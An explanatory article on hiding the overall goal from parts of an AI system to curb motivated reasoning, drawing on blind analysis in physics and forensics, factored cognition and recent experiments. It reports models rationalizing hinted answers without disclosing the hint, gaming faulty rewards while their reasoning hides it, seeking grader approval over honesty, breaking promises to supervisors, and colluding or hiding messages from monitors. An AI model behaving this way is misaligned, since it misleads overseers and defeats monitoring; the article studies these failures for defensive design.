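# Withholding the overall goal from parts of an AI system to prevent motivated reasoning

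## The problem of reasoning toward a wanted answer, and the idea of hiding the goal

Withholding the overall goal is a proposed safety technique for AI systems made of several parts. The designer divides a task among components, which may be single calls to a language model, steps in a chain of reasoning, agents in a team, or models that check other models. Some components are goal-blind, meaning they work without information about the result people want from the whole system, including any answer someone hopes for. Without information about which conclusion people want, a component has, in principle, nothing to slant its reasoning toward. Scientists have long blinded themselves to their own results for the same reason, and in AI the idea goes back at least to 2018.

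Suppose a company asks an AI system whether to buy a maker of industrial pumps for $40 million, and the chief executive's request makes it plain that she wants the purchase. The system has to read the firm's accounts, estimate its value and recommend for or against. One common formula values a firm at next year's cash flow divided by the difference between the discount rate and the long-run growth rate. With a cash flow of $2.4 million and a discount rate of 9%, growth of 2% a year gives a value of about $34 million, and growth of 4% gives $48 million. The accounts could support either growth figure. A system that favors the higher one, and makes a few similar choices elsewhere in the analysis, can recommend the purchase without stating anything false.

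Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. People who already want a particular conclusion stress what supports it and play down what does not. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where people want the right conclusion whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular one. An analyst with an accuracy goal tries to find out what the pump maker is worth, while one with a directional goal looks for a valuation above $40 million. Kunda argues that people with a directional goal try to build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and give up the conclusion if they fail. The bias enters as they search for that justification, because they mainly recall facts and rules that help, and do not notice that a different goal would have led them to recall different ones.

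Asking for objectivity does not reliably remove bias. Kunda reviewed experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others showed less bias, but only if they learned of this before they saw the evidence. In several other studies, incentives or instructions to be accurate did not remove the bias. Most of these experiments studied hasty judgment in people who had no preferred conclusion, so they apply to the company's case only by analogy.

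Kunda was writing against critics who thought that prior beliefs could explain all the supposed effects of motives. The dispute is not fully settled, and Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, still treat how to tell a motivated bias from one with another source as an open question. With language models, the problem arises whenever the wanted answer, whether it is in the request or in the training signal, shifts the reasoning, so we don't need to settle whether the model wants anything.

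Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and it is called faithful if it reflects what actually led there. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that a chain of thought can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. It can mislead by being a rationalization, which is a justification written for a conclusion reached on other grounds. If the system settled on "buy" because the chief executive wanted it, and then wrote three pages about the market for pumps, those pages are a rationalization even if every fact in them is right. Motivated reasoning slants the search for evidence, whereas rationalization can begin after the search is over. A reader who has only the text often can't tell which occurred.

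A model can also learn during training to favour the answer people want. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, and training makes those that received a high score, called the reward, more likely. If executives score the reports and favour those that agree with them, training will strengthen agreement along with skill. A model trained this way may favour the purchase even when the request leaves out the chief executive's wishes. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high reward through behaviour that its designers did not want.

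The company could add a monitor, a model that reads another model's actions or reasoning and flags misbehaviour. But a monitor may let a slanted valuation pass. That would be collusion if the components were cooperating toward an end that their overseers do not want. Collusion is most worrying in untrusted monitoring, where the monitor might itself misbehave and is often a copy of the model it checks. Colluding components may need to communicate unnoticed, which they could do through steganography, the hiding of a message inside ordinary-looking text. A model could also hide reasoning steps from readers within its own chain of thought, which is called encoded reasoning.

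### Three things to withhold

A designer can withhold three things from a component: the goal, the reward for the final outcome, and an open channel to other components.

Withholding the goal changes what a component reads, and is meant to stop motivated reasoning and the rationalization that goes with it. In the purchase example, one component receives the accounts and a question about how fast the firm is likely to grow. Its instructions don't mention a purchase, a price or a chief executive. The method works only on bias that comes from what the component reads, so it wouldn't remove a habit of optimism learned in training.

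To withhold the reward, the designer trains the component on the merits of its growth estimate, for instance by comparing it with the growth that similar firms went on to have, and ignores whether the executives liked the final recommendation. Training each step only on its own immediate reward, and not on what follows from it, is called myopic optimization. *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the reason with lions. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, so a visual cortex that learned from pleasant and unpleasant results would learn not to recognize lions, and the person would be eaten. Such learning suits the parts of a brain that choose actions but damages the parts that judge facts. The essay is partly speculative and concedes that the boundary is fuzzy, since turning one's head to check on a yellowish blob is an action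 that helps make a judgment. Much of the work on the pump maker also mixes action and judgment, because somebody has to decide which contracts to look up. Withholding the reward also guards against collusion, because components that all gain from one final score share an incentive to get the recommendation past the monitor.

The designer can limit what a component passes on by narrowing the channel. The growth component, for example, might send only a number, with no commentary. If the next component needs prose, the designer can put a paraphraser between them, a model that rewords each message while keeping its meaning. This defends against steganography, and so against any collusion that depends on secret signals. It doesn't correct a slant in the message's plain meaning, because an inflated estimate of 4% is still 4% after rewording.

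Each of these measures makes the system less accurate, slower, more expensive or more limited in the tasks it can do. For example, a component that isn't told about the purchase may waste time analyzing parts of the accounts that no buyer would care about.

### Blinding among people

Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* begins with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to add numbers by pawing the ground. He could still do this when his trainer was out of the room. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst proposed a trial in which nobody present knew both numbers, and the horse failed. Nobody had ever told him the answers, but he had been responding to small cues that onlookers gave unknowingly. Similarly, hiding the goal from one component of an AI system is not enough if others know the goal and can leak it.

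Physicists worry that knowing a result will influence how they analyze the data. In 1932, Frank Dunnington was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. He asked his machinist to build an angle in the apparatus close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and avoided learning the true angle until he had finished. Without it he could not calculate his result, so he could not steer it toward an expected value.

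Klein and Roodman use a short calculation to show how small biases can add up to a false signal. An analyst looking for a rare signal passes the data through a series of filters, called cuts. Suppose 2,500 background events enter ten cuts, each of which should keep 90%. About 870 should survive, with a random scatter of about 30, the square root of that number. If the analyst watches the result while tuning the cuts, and each cut keeps 1% more than it should, the surplus compounds to 1.01¹⁰ − 1, or roughly 10%. That is about 90 extra events, three times the scatter, and physicists would normally take an excess of that size seriously. Klein and Roodman add that a 1% bias on every cut is hard to reach in practice. Still, a valuation that multiplies ten estimates, each slightly too high, would be inflated in the same way.

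It is harder to establish whether physicists have steered their results. Klein and Roodman took past measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron, and compared each with the average published before it and with the modern value. The measurements were closer to the old averages. Chi-squared, a measure of misfit, was 131 against the old averages and 250 against the modern values, with about 83 degrees of freedom in both cases. Klein and Roodman acknowledge that shared techniques with a common flaw could produce the same pattern. *On the measurement of cosmological parameters* (Croft and Dailey, 2011) found a similar oddity in 28 measurements of the density of dark energy published since 2003. Only 2 were more than one standard error from the value that the WMAP satellite had helped to establish, whereas chance alone would put about nine that far away. Confirmation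 bias would explain this, but so would error bars that were too large.

Cosmologists now routinely blind their analyses. *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* (2025) describes two layers of blinding. The team first worked on a catalogue of galaxies whose measured shapes it had deliberately shifted, and it hid the parameter values on its own plots until the analysis had passed a set of consistency tests.

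Forensic science offers more direct comparisons. *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) used DNA evidence from a gang rape case in which one assailant had named other men under a plea bargain. The analysts on the case had concluded that they could not exclude one of these men as a contributor to the mixed sample. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data, without the background of the case, to 17 examiners at one laboratory. Twelve excluded the man, four called the data inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts. The study had no matching group of examiners who knew the background, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from context. In an earlier experiment, described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own previous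 judgments after the experimenters led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

Blinding also affects people who check others' work, as a monitor does. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) cites the one empirical study of verification in firearms examination. The odds that a second examiner disagreed with the first were five times higher when the second did not know the first's conclusion. The blind checkers were more independent, but the study could not show whether they were more accurate, because it used real casework in which nobody knew the true answer.

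Some critics reply that context makes examiners more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* counters with a model by Bill Thompson, in which irrelevant information lowers the threshold for declaring a match and can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. Even if Thompson is right, withholding biasing information can be difficult. *Biased and Biasing* points out that it is sometimes in the evidence itself, much as the pump maker's accounts might include a bill for advice on a sale. Over 80% of the laboratories in the survey *DNAmix 2021* also had no mechanism for filtering out such information.

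Physicists also complain that an analyst who cannot look freely at the data will miss surprises. Klein and Roodman quote a colleague who was searching for a rare particle decay and, because of an earlier limit, put all his effort into reducing backgrounds. He then heard that another laboratory had seen a signal a hundred times larger than the limit. The signal was also in his own data, and he could have found it on the first day. Klein and Roodman advise hiding as little as possible, and they claim only that blinding removes unintentional bias, not deliberate bias. The human precedent therefore supports hiding a goal from an honest component much more strongly than hiding it from one that colludes.

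### From factored cognition to split models

In AI, an early version of the idea came from Ought, a non-profit research organisation, though Ought had a somewhat different purpose. Its talk *Factored Cognition* (2018) asks whether people can solve difficult problems by combining small contributions from individuals "who don't know the big picture". Factored cognition means splitting a problem into small, mostly independent tasks, each done without sight of the whole. The talk presents this as an answer to a problem of trust. If developers train a system only on its success at a task, they do not observe the decisions inside it and cannot be confident what it is trying to do. Ought wanted to supervise the reasoning steps as well, so that a bad outcome could only come through a series of steps that people endorsed.

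The design anticipated all three kinds of withholding, although preventing motivated reasoning was not its stated aim. Each participant worked on one question in an isolated workspace, for perhaps 15 minutes, so that no unobserved state could build up over time. The objective was to choose steps that people would endorse after deliberation. Ought's later primer, also titled *Factored Cognition*, calls this approach process-based, in contrast to outcome-based training on final results. Ought also saw a security advantage in keeping the messages between workspaces short. At the end of the year, Ought (2018) described its experiments as exploratory and not designed to give substantial evidence either way. The talk had already included a hard case, a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook, which a reader normally solves with concepts built up over many earlier exercises.

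Other proposals separate capability from desire. An agent usually combines goals, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan and the means to act, but different systems can supply these. When a company hires a management consultant, the consultant plans and the company keeps the goal. An AI planner might likewise work out how to acquire the pump maker without having a stake in whether the deal goes through. Such a planner has to read the goal to plan for it, so it is not goal-blind. It may also be hard to train a strong general planner without accidentally giving it goals of its own, which could distort its plans as a conflict of interest distorts a consultant's.

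When models began to write long chains of thought, researchers started to consider dividing a single model's work into parts. abramdemski, a writer on the forum LessWrong, referred readers to one such proposal, *Why Don't We Just… Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser?*, a post that came out of discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The shoggoth is the model that does the thinking. It is named after a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that became a nickname for the alien inner workings of language models. The face is a separate model that turns this thinking into an answer for the user, and a paraphraser rewords the text that passes between them. Training for a pleasing answer then acts on the face, which puts less pressure on the reasoning to look pleasing too.

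## How language models rationalize, and where the motive comes from

A language model can favor an answer because the prompt indicates that it is wanted, as the chief executive's request did, or because training built that preference into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model works. Withholding the goal removes only the motive that comes from the prompt.

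### Motives in the prompt

Researchers test whether something in a prompt has slanted a model's answer by asking the same question with and without a hint toward one of the answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), which used a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts, the positions of the answers in the worked examples followed a pattern, and in others an authority figure suggested an answer. The models' answers shifted toward the ones hinted at, but their explanations never mentioned the hints.

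*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) defines motivated reasoning by the same comparison. Let *a* be the model's answer to a multiple-choice question when the prompt has no hint, and *a(h)* its answer when the prompt hints at choice *h*. The response is motivated if *a* ≠ *h* and *a(h)* = *h*, meaning that the model switches to the hinted choice. It is resistant if *a* ≠ *h* and *a(h)* = *a*, and aligned if *a* = *h* and *a(h)* = *h*, meaning that the model would have picked the hinted choice anyway. Motivated and aligned responses both end in the hinted choice, and the reasoning that leads to it can look the same too. Telling them apart for certain requires running the question again without the hint. The company could do this by ordering a second valuation from a system that has not seen the chief executive's request.

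Mirtaheri and Belkin tested three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B). The questions came from four benchmarks, covering academic subjects (MMLU), algebra word problems (AQuA), science (ARC-Challenge) and common sense (CommonsenseQA). The most effective hint was a conversation in which the model appeared to have answered already, followed by a request to explain its reasoning. An expert's suggestion worked less well, and a formatting tag that marked one choice as correct worked least. The models kept their own answer most often on algebra problems and switched much more readily on common-sense questions. It is much harder to build a plausible case for a wrong answer to an algebra problem than for a wrong estimate of how fast a pump maker will grow.

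Some of the behavior labeled "motivated" is innocent. Mirtaheri and Belkin wrote a hint for every answer choice, including the correct one, so some of the switches will have gone from wrong to right. An expert's opinion is also evidence, and a model that changes its answer because of it may be reasonable. It goes wrong if it then argues for the new answer without mentioning the expert. In the most effective hint, the user also comes close to asking for a rationalization by requesting an explanation of an answer that is already there.

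Part of the slant exists before the model writes a word. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, which are small statistical predictors, on the models' activations, the internal values a model computes as it processes text. Probes on the activations from just after the prompt, before any reasoning, distinguished responses that would turn out to be motivated from all others with a score of 65% to 82%. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random motivated case above a random case of another kind, so guessing would give 50%, and prediction at the low end of the range is weak. On the narrower task of telling motivated from aligned responses, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model used as a monitor, even though the monitor had the complete reasoning and a description of the hint. Probes on the activations at the end of the reasoning did better than the monitor,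 though only slightly for Llama.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also used probes to recover which choice the hint had named. For Qwen on MMLU questions with an expert's hint, a probe on one middle layer was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy fell close to the chance level of 25% midway and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The accuracy curve alone does not show that the hint determined the answer, because at the end of the reasoning probes could usually recover the hint even from responses that had rejected it. But it does suggest that a long chain of thought will not dilute a hint. The model can go back to the hint while it remains in the context, which is one reason to answer subquestions in separate contexts.

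### Cues that bias people

If the cues that bias people also biased models, designers could use psychology research to decide what to delete from prompts. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments with ten models. In one of the original experiments, people read a summary of a 2007 American energy law and rated their support for it. Some expected to justify their party affiliation afterwards, which gave them what Kunda calls a directional goal, and they moved toward their party's position. Others expected to justify their opinion of the law, which gave them an accuracy goal, and they answered much like people who had received no such instruction.

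The models received the same texts and replied with numbers. If they responded to motives as people do, their average support should have risen and fallen across versions of the experiment as people's did. Pate and colleagues measured the match with Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, and found no strong positive correlation for any model in any study. The highest was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, and that model averaged 0.24 over the four studies. In smaller follow-up tests, asking for reasons or supplying demographic profiles did not produce the human pattern either. Many models often declined to give an opinion, and only three of the ten answered enough questions to be compared in all four studies.

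Dash and colleagues (2025), by contrast, found human-like motivated reasoning in models to which they had assigned personas, and Pate and colleagues think that any motivations models display may depend heavily on the persona. A reminder to justify one's party presumably works on people because they have a party, and a model without a persona may have no such loyalty for the reminder to act on. The negative result shows that the human literature is a poor guide to which cues matter for models. It does not show that models are unaffected by knowing which answer is wanted, since plain hints easily sway them. A designer who wants to know whether a sentence in the prompt biases a component has to run the component with and without it.

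### Motives in the weights

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a preference into a model, then gave it a prompt that asked for the opposite. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in five settings. In one, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. The other four involved everyday choices, with a separate training run for each preference: the safe option, the gamble, the immediate payoff, or the larger payoff later. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training prompt, and training pushed it toward the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest.

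For the tests, they added a "constitution" to the prompt, a list of principles that opposed the training. For example, a model trained to take quick payoffs was told to look for long-term benefit. As training went on, the models followed the constitution less, and more of their reasoning consisted of strained arguments that they were following it. One model took the immediate payoff and played down the later one, writing "I may not even need it in a year". Another argued that a racist essay would be good for society because it would "get people angry, thus raising awareness". The subject matter cannot explain the result, because the model trained on gambles found reasons to gamble when the constitution called for safety, and the model trained on safe options did the reverse.

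Howe and Carroll measured the growth of this reasoning with a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They gave it the constitution and the user's question, and had it score each chain of thought from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). As a check, one of the researchers scored 50 examples by hand. These scores matched the model's in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. This is good agreement, although all 50 examples came from one setting and one stage of training.

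The main test prompt may have exaggerated the effect, because it told the model to state what it thought the right response was before working through the principles. That order encourages justification after the fact. When Howe and Carroll simply told the models to follow the constitution rigorously, compliance was higher on average, but in most settings it still fell during training and motivated reasoning still grew, though less smoothly. They ran each experiment only once. They doubt that a leading company would train a model entirely on data that conflicted with its later instructions, and they leave open what a 5% share of such data would do.

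Even with these reservations, the experiment gives reason to doubt that editing prompts alone can prevent motivated reasoning. Omitting a goal is a milder step than asking for its opposite, and in this experiment even asking for the opposite became less effective as training continued.

### Faithful reasoning that still misleads

A chain of thought can be both faithful and motivated, because it may accurately report reasoning that was biased toward a conclusion. Suppose a model trained on executives' approval works through the pump maker's contracts one by one, looks harder at the ones that promise growth, and accurately writes down each step. A model might also write a careful and balanced argument that had no part in its decision, which would be unfaithful without being slanted. Howe and Carroll call the two properties orthogonal, which implies that better faithfulness would not by itself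 cure motivated reasoning. It would, however, have helped with the responses that Mirtaheri and Belkin studied, where the reasoning left out a hint that had changed the answer.

Slanted reasoning may persuade a monitor even when the record of it is honest. Howe and Carroll used the original Llama 3 8B, in effect a copy of the model from before its training, as a monitor to judge whether responses followed the constitution. They ran it once with the constitution and the final answer, and once with the reasoning as well. They counted the violations that the monitor caught from the answer alone but approved when it also had the reasoning. This count rose over training in all five settings.

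The count leaves out any violations that the monitor caught because it had the reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the monitor would do better overall without it. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone, although OpenAI too worries that this advantage is fragile. A sensible precaution might be to run the monitor with and without the reasoning and look into any case where the reasoning changes its verdict. The run without the reasoning resembles the blind checking of firearms evidence.

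When Howe and Carroll used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor, the reasoning misled it on only 0 to 2 of about 60 items, and the number did not grow with training. However, companies usually monitor with small models to save time and money. A small monitor could in principle pass uncertain cases to a larger one, but it would not pass on the cases where it found the argument convincing.

A stronger monitor helps only if the reasoning contains signs of the problem. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe training that leaves very few. They trained two versions of each of three open models, which had 20, 30 and 120 billion parameters. They rewarded one version for doing what the prompt asked and gave the other a faulty reward for doing something else. In the first task, the prompt set a word limit, and the faulty reward went to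 answers that exceeded it. In the second, the model compared two responses that people had liked equally, and the faulty reward went to choosing the one written by a Gemini model. In the third, the model wrote programs, and the faulty reward went to those that passed some of the tests but failed at least one.

Both versions then received identical prompts, so nothing in the text could explain a difference between them. The models trained with the faulty reward did what it favored at least 93% of the time in the first two tasks and at least 59% in the programming task, against an average of 5% for the properly trained versions. Their reasoning rarely revealed this. A model would discuss how to stay within the word limit and then write an answer up to three times too long. GPT-5.6 Luna, which monitored the reasoning, flagged only 18% of the violations. This fault differs somewhat from the one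 in Howe and Carroll's experiment, because these models reasoned about the stated task and then did something else, without arguing for breaking the instruction.

Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy that runs against the idea of withholding the goal. They had a language model describe what the reward seemed to favor, based on sample responses and the rewards these had earned, and added the description to the prompts during training. The models being trained began to discuss the reward openly in their reasoning, with remarks such as "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitoring improved by an average of 24 and 42 percentage points on two measures that penalize both missed violations and false alarms. If a component already has a motive in its weights, keeping the goal out of its prompt could therefore make the motive harder to detect without weakening it. A designer should know whether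 a motive comes from the weights or the prompt before deciding what to delete.

### Learning to side with the grader

The models in these experiments learned narrow preferences, for gambles or for long answers. Training could also teach a model a more general tendency to work out what the grader rewards and produce it. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

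The study separates the two by changing what a model believes. Højmark and colleagues wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which a grader rewards one programming style and another party prefers the opposite style. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The grader gap is how often the first copy uses the style its grader favors, minus how often the second copy uses that same style. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader over the other party. Earlier tests described only a grader's preference, so a model might have adopted the style because it assumed users would like it too. Giving the other party the opposite preference rules out that explanation.

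Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, taken from a training run before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 programming tests, grew between the early and the late snapshots, whether the other party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

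They then repeated the procedure with honesty in place of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. A snapshot from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that the leadership wanted honesty. With the preferences swapped, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

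The test prompts did not state what the grader rewarded, so the model had to recall it from its training documents, and in some transcripts it did so explicitly. This shows directly that a component can act on a goal missing from its prompt. Small leftovers in a prompt can also reveal a goal. In another transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the user's request. An editor who removes the goal from a prompt would therefore also have to remove signs of how the work will be scored, and a reward-seeking model might still guess the goal.

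Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average grader gap on one style feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned cheating on tests, which suggests that the gpt-oss-120b model had learned a broader habit than the specific trick that earned it reward. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also assume that training on the documents changes only the intended belief, which they could not fully check.

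### From small models to current ones

Mirtaheri and Belkin, like Howe and Carroll, worked with models far smaller than those that companies now sell. Mirtaheri and Belkin's smallest model was the most easily swayed, but Young's results give little support to the idea that the problem fades with size. He tested 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on 498 questions, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model. The smallest model moved to the hinted answer 26% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, did so 41% of the time.

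Model size did not predict how often a model acknowledged the hint either. The share of swayed responses whose reasoning acknowledged it ranged from 40% to 90%, and the number of parameters active at each step explained only 7% of the variation between models. Two models with 32 billion parameters differed by 25 percentage points. The absolute figures are less reliable than the comparison between models, because they depend on how the hints are worded and who judges the responses. Young reports 75% for DeepSeek-R1, whereas an earlier study with less explicit hints found 39%.

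Commercial models show the same weakness. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 leading models in December 2025, again with hints toward wrong answers. The models followed hints that appealed to a user's opinion most often, 45.5% of the time. In the basic condition, they mentioned the hint unprompted in only 20.7% of all trials, with GPT-5.2 at 2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 48.5%. The 20.7% includes trials in which the hint had no effect, where omitting it matters little. Mehta also searched for keywords in the models' responses, and Young found that models mention hints far more often in their thinking (roughly 88%) than in the answer the user receives (roughly 29%).

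Mehta tried two ways of getting models to disclose hints without removing them from the prompt. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Instructing them to look for hints and report them raised disclosure to 100%, but in a separate test without hints, the models still reported one 68% of the time. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points and made the models more likely to follow the hints. Removing the hint seems better where a designer can do so.

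Fewer experiments support carry-over for motives in the weights, but some of them involve larger models. Yan and Hewitt's results held at 120 billion parameters, and o3 was a leading commercial system. Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence that Anthropic has published about its own models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader during training tasks. The model's behavior changed and its reward fell, so the representation had been influencing what it did.

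## Answering subquestions in separate contexts

A hint can influence a model's reasoning for as long as it stays in the context, the text the model can read while it works. A designer who can't remove the hint from the user's request can still move most of the reasoning into contexts that never contained it. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested a way of doing this called factored decomposition, which applies Ought's idea of factored cognition but replaces people in isolated workspaces with calls to one language model.

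### How factored decomposition works

The model first receives the original question and writes a list of subquestions. It is told that somebody else will answer each one without seeing the original question, so each has to make sense by itself. A subquestion may contain a placeholder for an earlier answer. For example, the prompt includes a question about the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's record scorer. The subquestions are who holds the scoring record, then who that player's wife is, then what her maiden name is.

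Each subquestion without a placeholder goes to a fresh context that contains only that subquestion, general instructions and a few worked examples. The answers return to the first conversation, where the model uses them to fill in placeholders and may reword or drop the remaining subquestions. These two steps repeat until the model signals that it has enough information. In the last step, called recomposition, the model receives a new prompt containing the original question and all the subquestions with their answers, and picks a final answer.

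Suppose a user asks whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, and adds that they think the answer is no. The user is wrong, since The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004. Radhakrishnan and colleagues print this example without the user's suggested answer, but their prompt templates imply where it would appear.

| Call to the model | What it receives | Is the suggestion there? |
|---|---|---|
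| Choose the subquestions | The user's full message | Yes |
| Answer "When was the band The Shins formed?" | That subquestion alone | No |
| Answer "When was the band Paramore formed?" | That subquestion alone | No |
| Update the list | The user's full message and the two dates | Yes |
| Give the final answer | The user's full message, both subquestions and both dates | Yes |

The user's suggestion cannot affect the two calls that establish the dates. The model can side with the user only in the final call, where the prompt includes 1996 and 2004. In an ordinary chain of thought, it would recall both dates with the user's opinion already in the context, and might get one wrong in the user's favor.

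Let *q* be the question, *s* the suggestion and *M* the model. The model chooses each subquestion *qᵢ* based on *q* and *s*, but answers it from *qᵢ* alone, giving the subanswer *aᵢ* = *M*(*qᵢ*). The final answer is *M*(*q*, *s*, (*q₁*, *a₁*), …, (*qₙ*, *aₙ*)). So *s* can affect a subanswer only through the choice and wording of the subquestions, but it can still affect the final answer directly.

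### The effect of a wrong suggestion

Radhakrishnan and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used a single model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. They drew 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA contain questions that require several facts, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. They compared factored decomposition with ordinary chain of thought and with a prompt that gave worked examples but asked for no reasoning. They also tested a hybrid, in which the model wrote subquestions and answered them in one shared context, to distinguish the effect of splitting a question from the effect of answering its parts in separate contexts.

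Without any suggestion, the model answered 79.7% of the questions correctly with examples only, 86.0% with chain of thought and 81.8% with factored decomposition. Chain of thought therefore added 6.3 percentage points, and factored decomposition kept about a third of that gain. The hybrid scored 85.6%, only 0.4 points below chain of thought, so splitting questions into subquestions reduced accuracy very little, and answering them in separate contexts accounted for nearly all of the loss. The loss also varied by dataset. On HotpotQA, factored decomposition kept 6.0 of the 10.3 points that chain of thought added. On OpenBookQA, it scored 85.7%, below the 88.0% that the model scored with examples only.

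The team then added to each question a remark in which the user favored a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points with chain of thought, by 29.1 points with subquestions in a shared context, and by only 9.2 points with subquestions in separate contexts. The researchers found no mention of the remark in the reasoning samples they checked.

Subtracting these losses from the earlier scores leaves about 65% for chain of thought and 73% for factored decomposition. Factored decomposition is therefore about 4 points less accurate when nobody suggests an answer and about 8 points more accurate when somebody suggests a wrong one. On these figures, it would be more accurate overall only if more than about a third of all questions came with a wrong suggestion. This calculation leaves out correct suggestions, which would probably help chain of thought more, and any value in having reasoning that people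 can trust.

Splitting the question without separating the contexts made the model more vulnerable to the suggestion, so the protection appears to come from separation. However, the final prompt in factored decomposition also told the model that the subanswers were certainly correct and that it should "defer to them on all matters". The hybrid did not include this instruction, which may account for some of the difference between 29.1 and 9.2 points. The experiment did not test the two changes separately.

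Another experiment from the same year supports separation without relying on that instruction. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had the open model Llama 65B draft an answer, write questions to check the draft, answer them and revise. When the model answered the checking questions with its draft in the context, it tended to repeat the draft's mistakes. For short biographies, a factual accuracy score rose from 60.8 to 63.7 when each checking question had its own context. On one task that asked for lists of people, the model did best when it answered all the questions together in a context without the draft. Removing the draft helped more consistently than separating the questions. The bias in this experiment came from the model's own earlier answer, which resembles a wanted conclusion but doesn't involve pressure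 from a user.

Factored decomposition showed no clear advantage over other reasoning methods against a different bias. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rearranged the worked examples so that the correct choice was always "A", then tested questions with other correct answers. Accuracy fell by 7.1 points with examples only, 1.2 with chain of thought and 2.8 with the hybrid. It rose by 2.1 with factored decomposition, which they attribute to noise. Any kind of reasoning seems to have been enough to remove most of the bias. Separation may have added so little because a pattern of letters, unlike a user's opinion, gives the model no particular claim to argue for.

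### Whether the final answer depends on the reasoning

Separate contexts would be of little use if the model ignored the subanswers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues checked for this in two ways. One was a truncation test, in which they cut the reasoning off after each step and asked for the final answer again. If the model reaches the same answer from the first few steps, it probably did not need the rest. They plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the reasoning remained, and measured the area between this curve and a constant 100%. A larger area means the answer depends on more of the reasoning. The area was 10.8 for chain of thought, 11.7 for the hybrid and 20.5 for factored decomposition.

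In the corruption test, the model inserted a mistake into one step and regenerated everything after it. The final answer changed in 9.6% of cases with chain of thought, 28.7% with the hybrid and 33.6% with factored decomposition. In one corrupted chain of thought, the model wrote that seeing a full moon would turn a person into a wolf, then concluded that nothing in particular happens. The answer was right, but the model cannot have reached it by following its written reasoning. More than two thirds of the corrupted samples contained mistakes that should have changed the answer, so even 33.6% is well below what fully faithful reasoning would produce.

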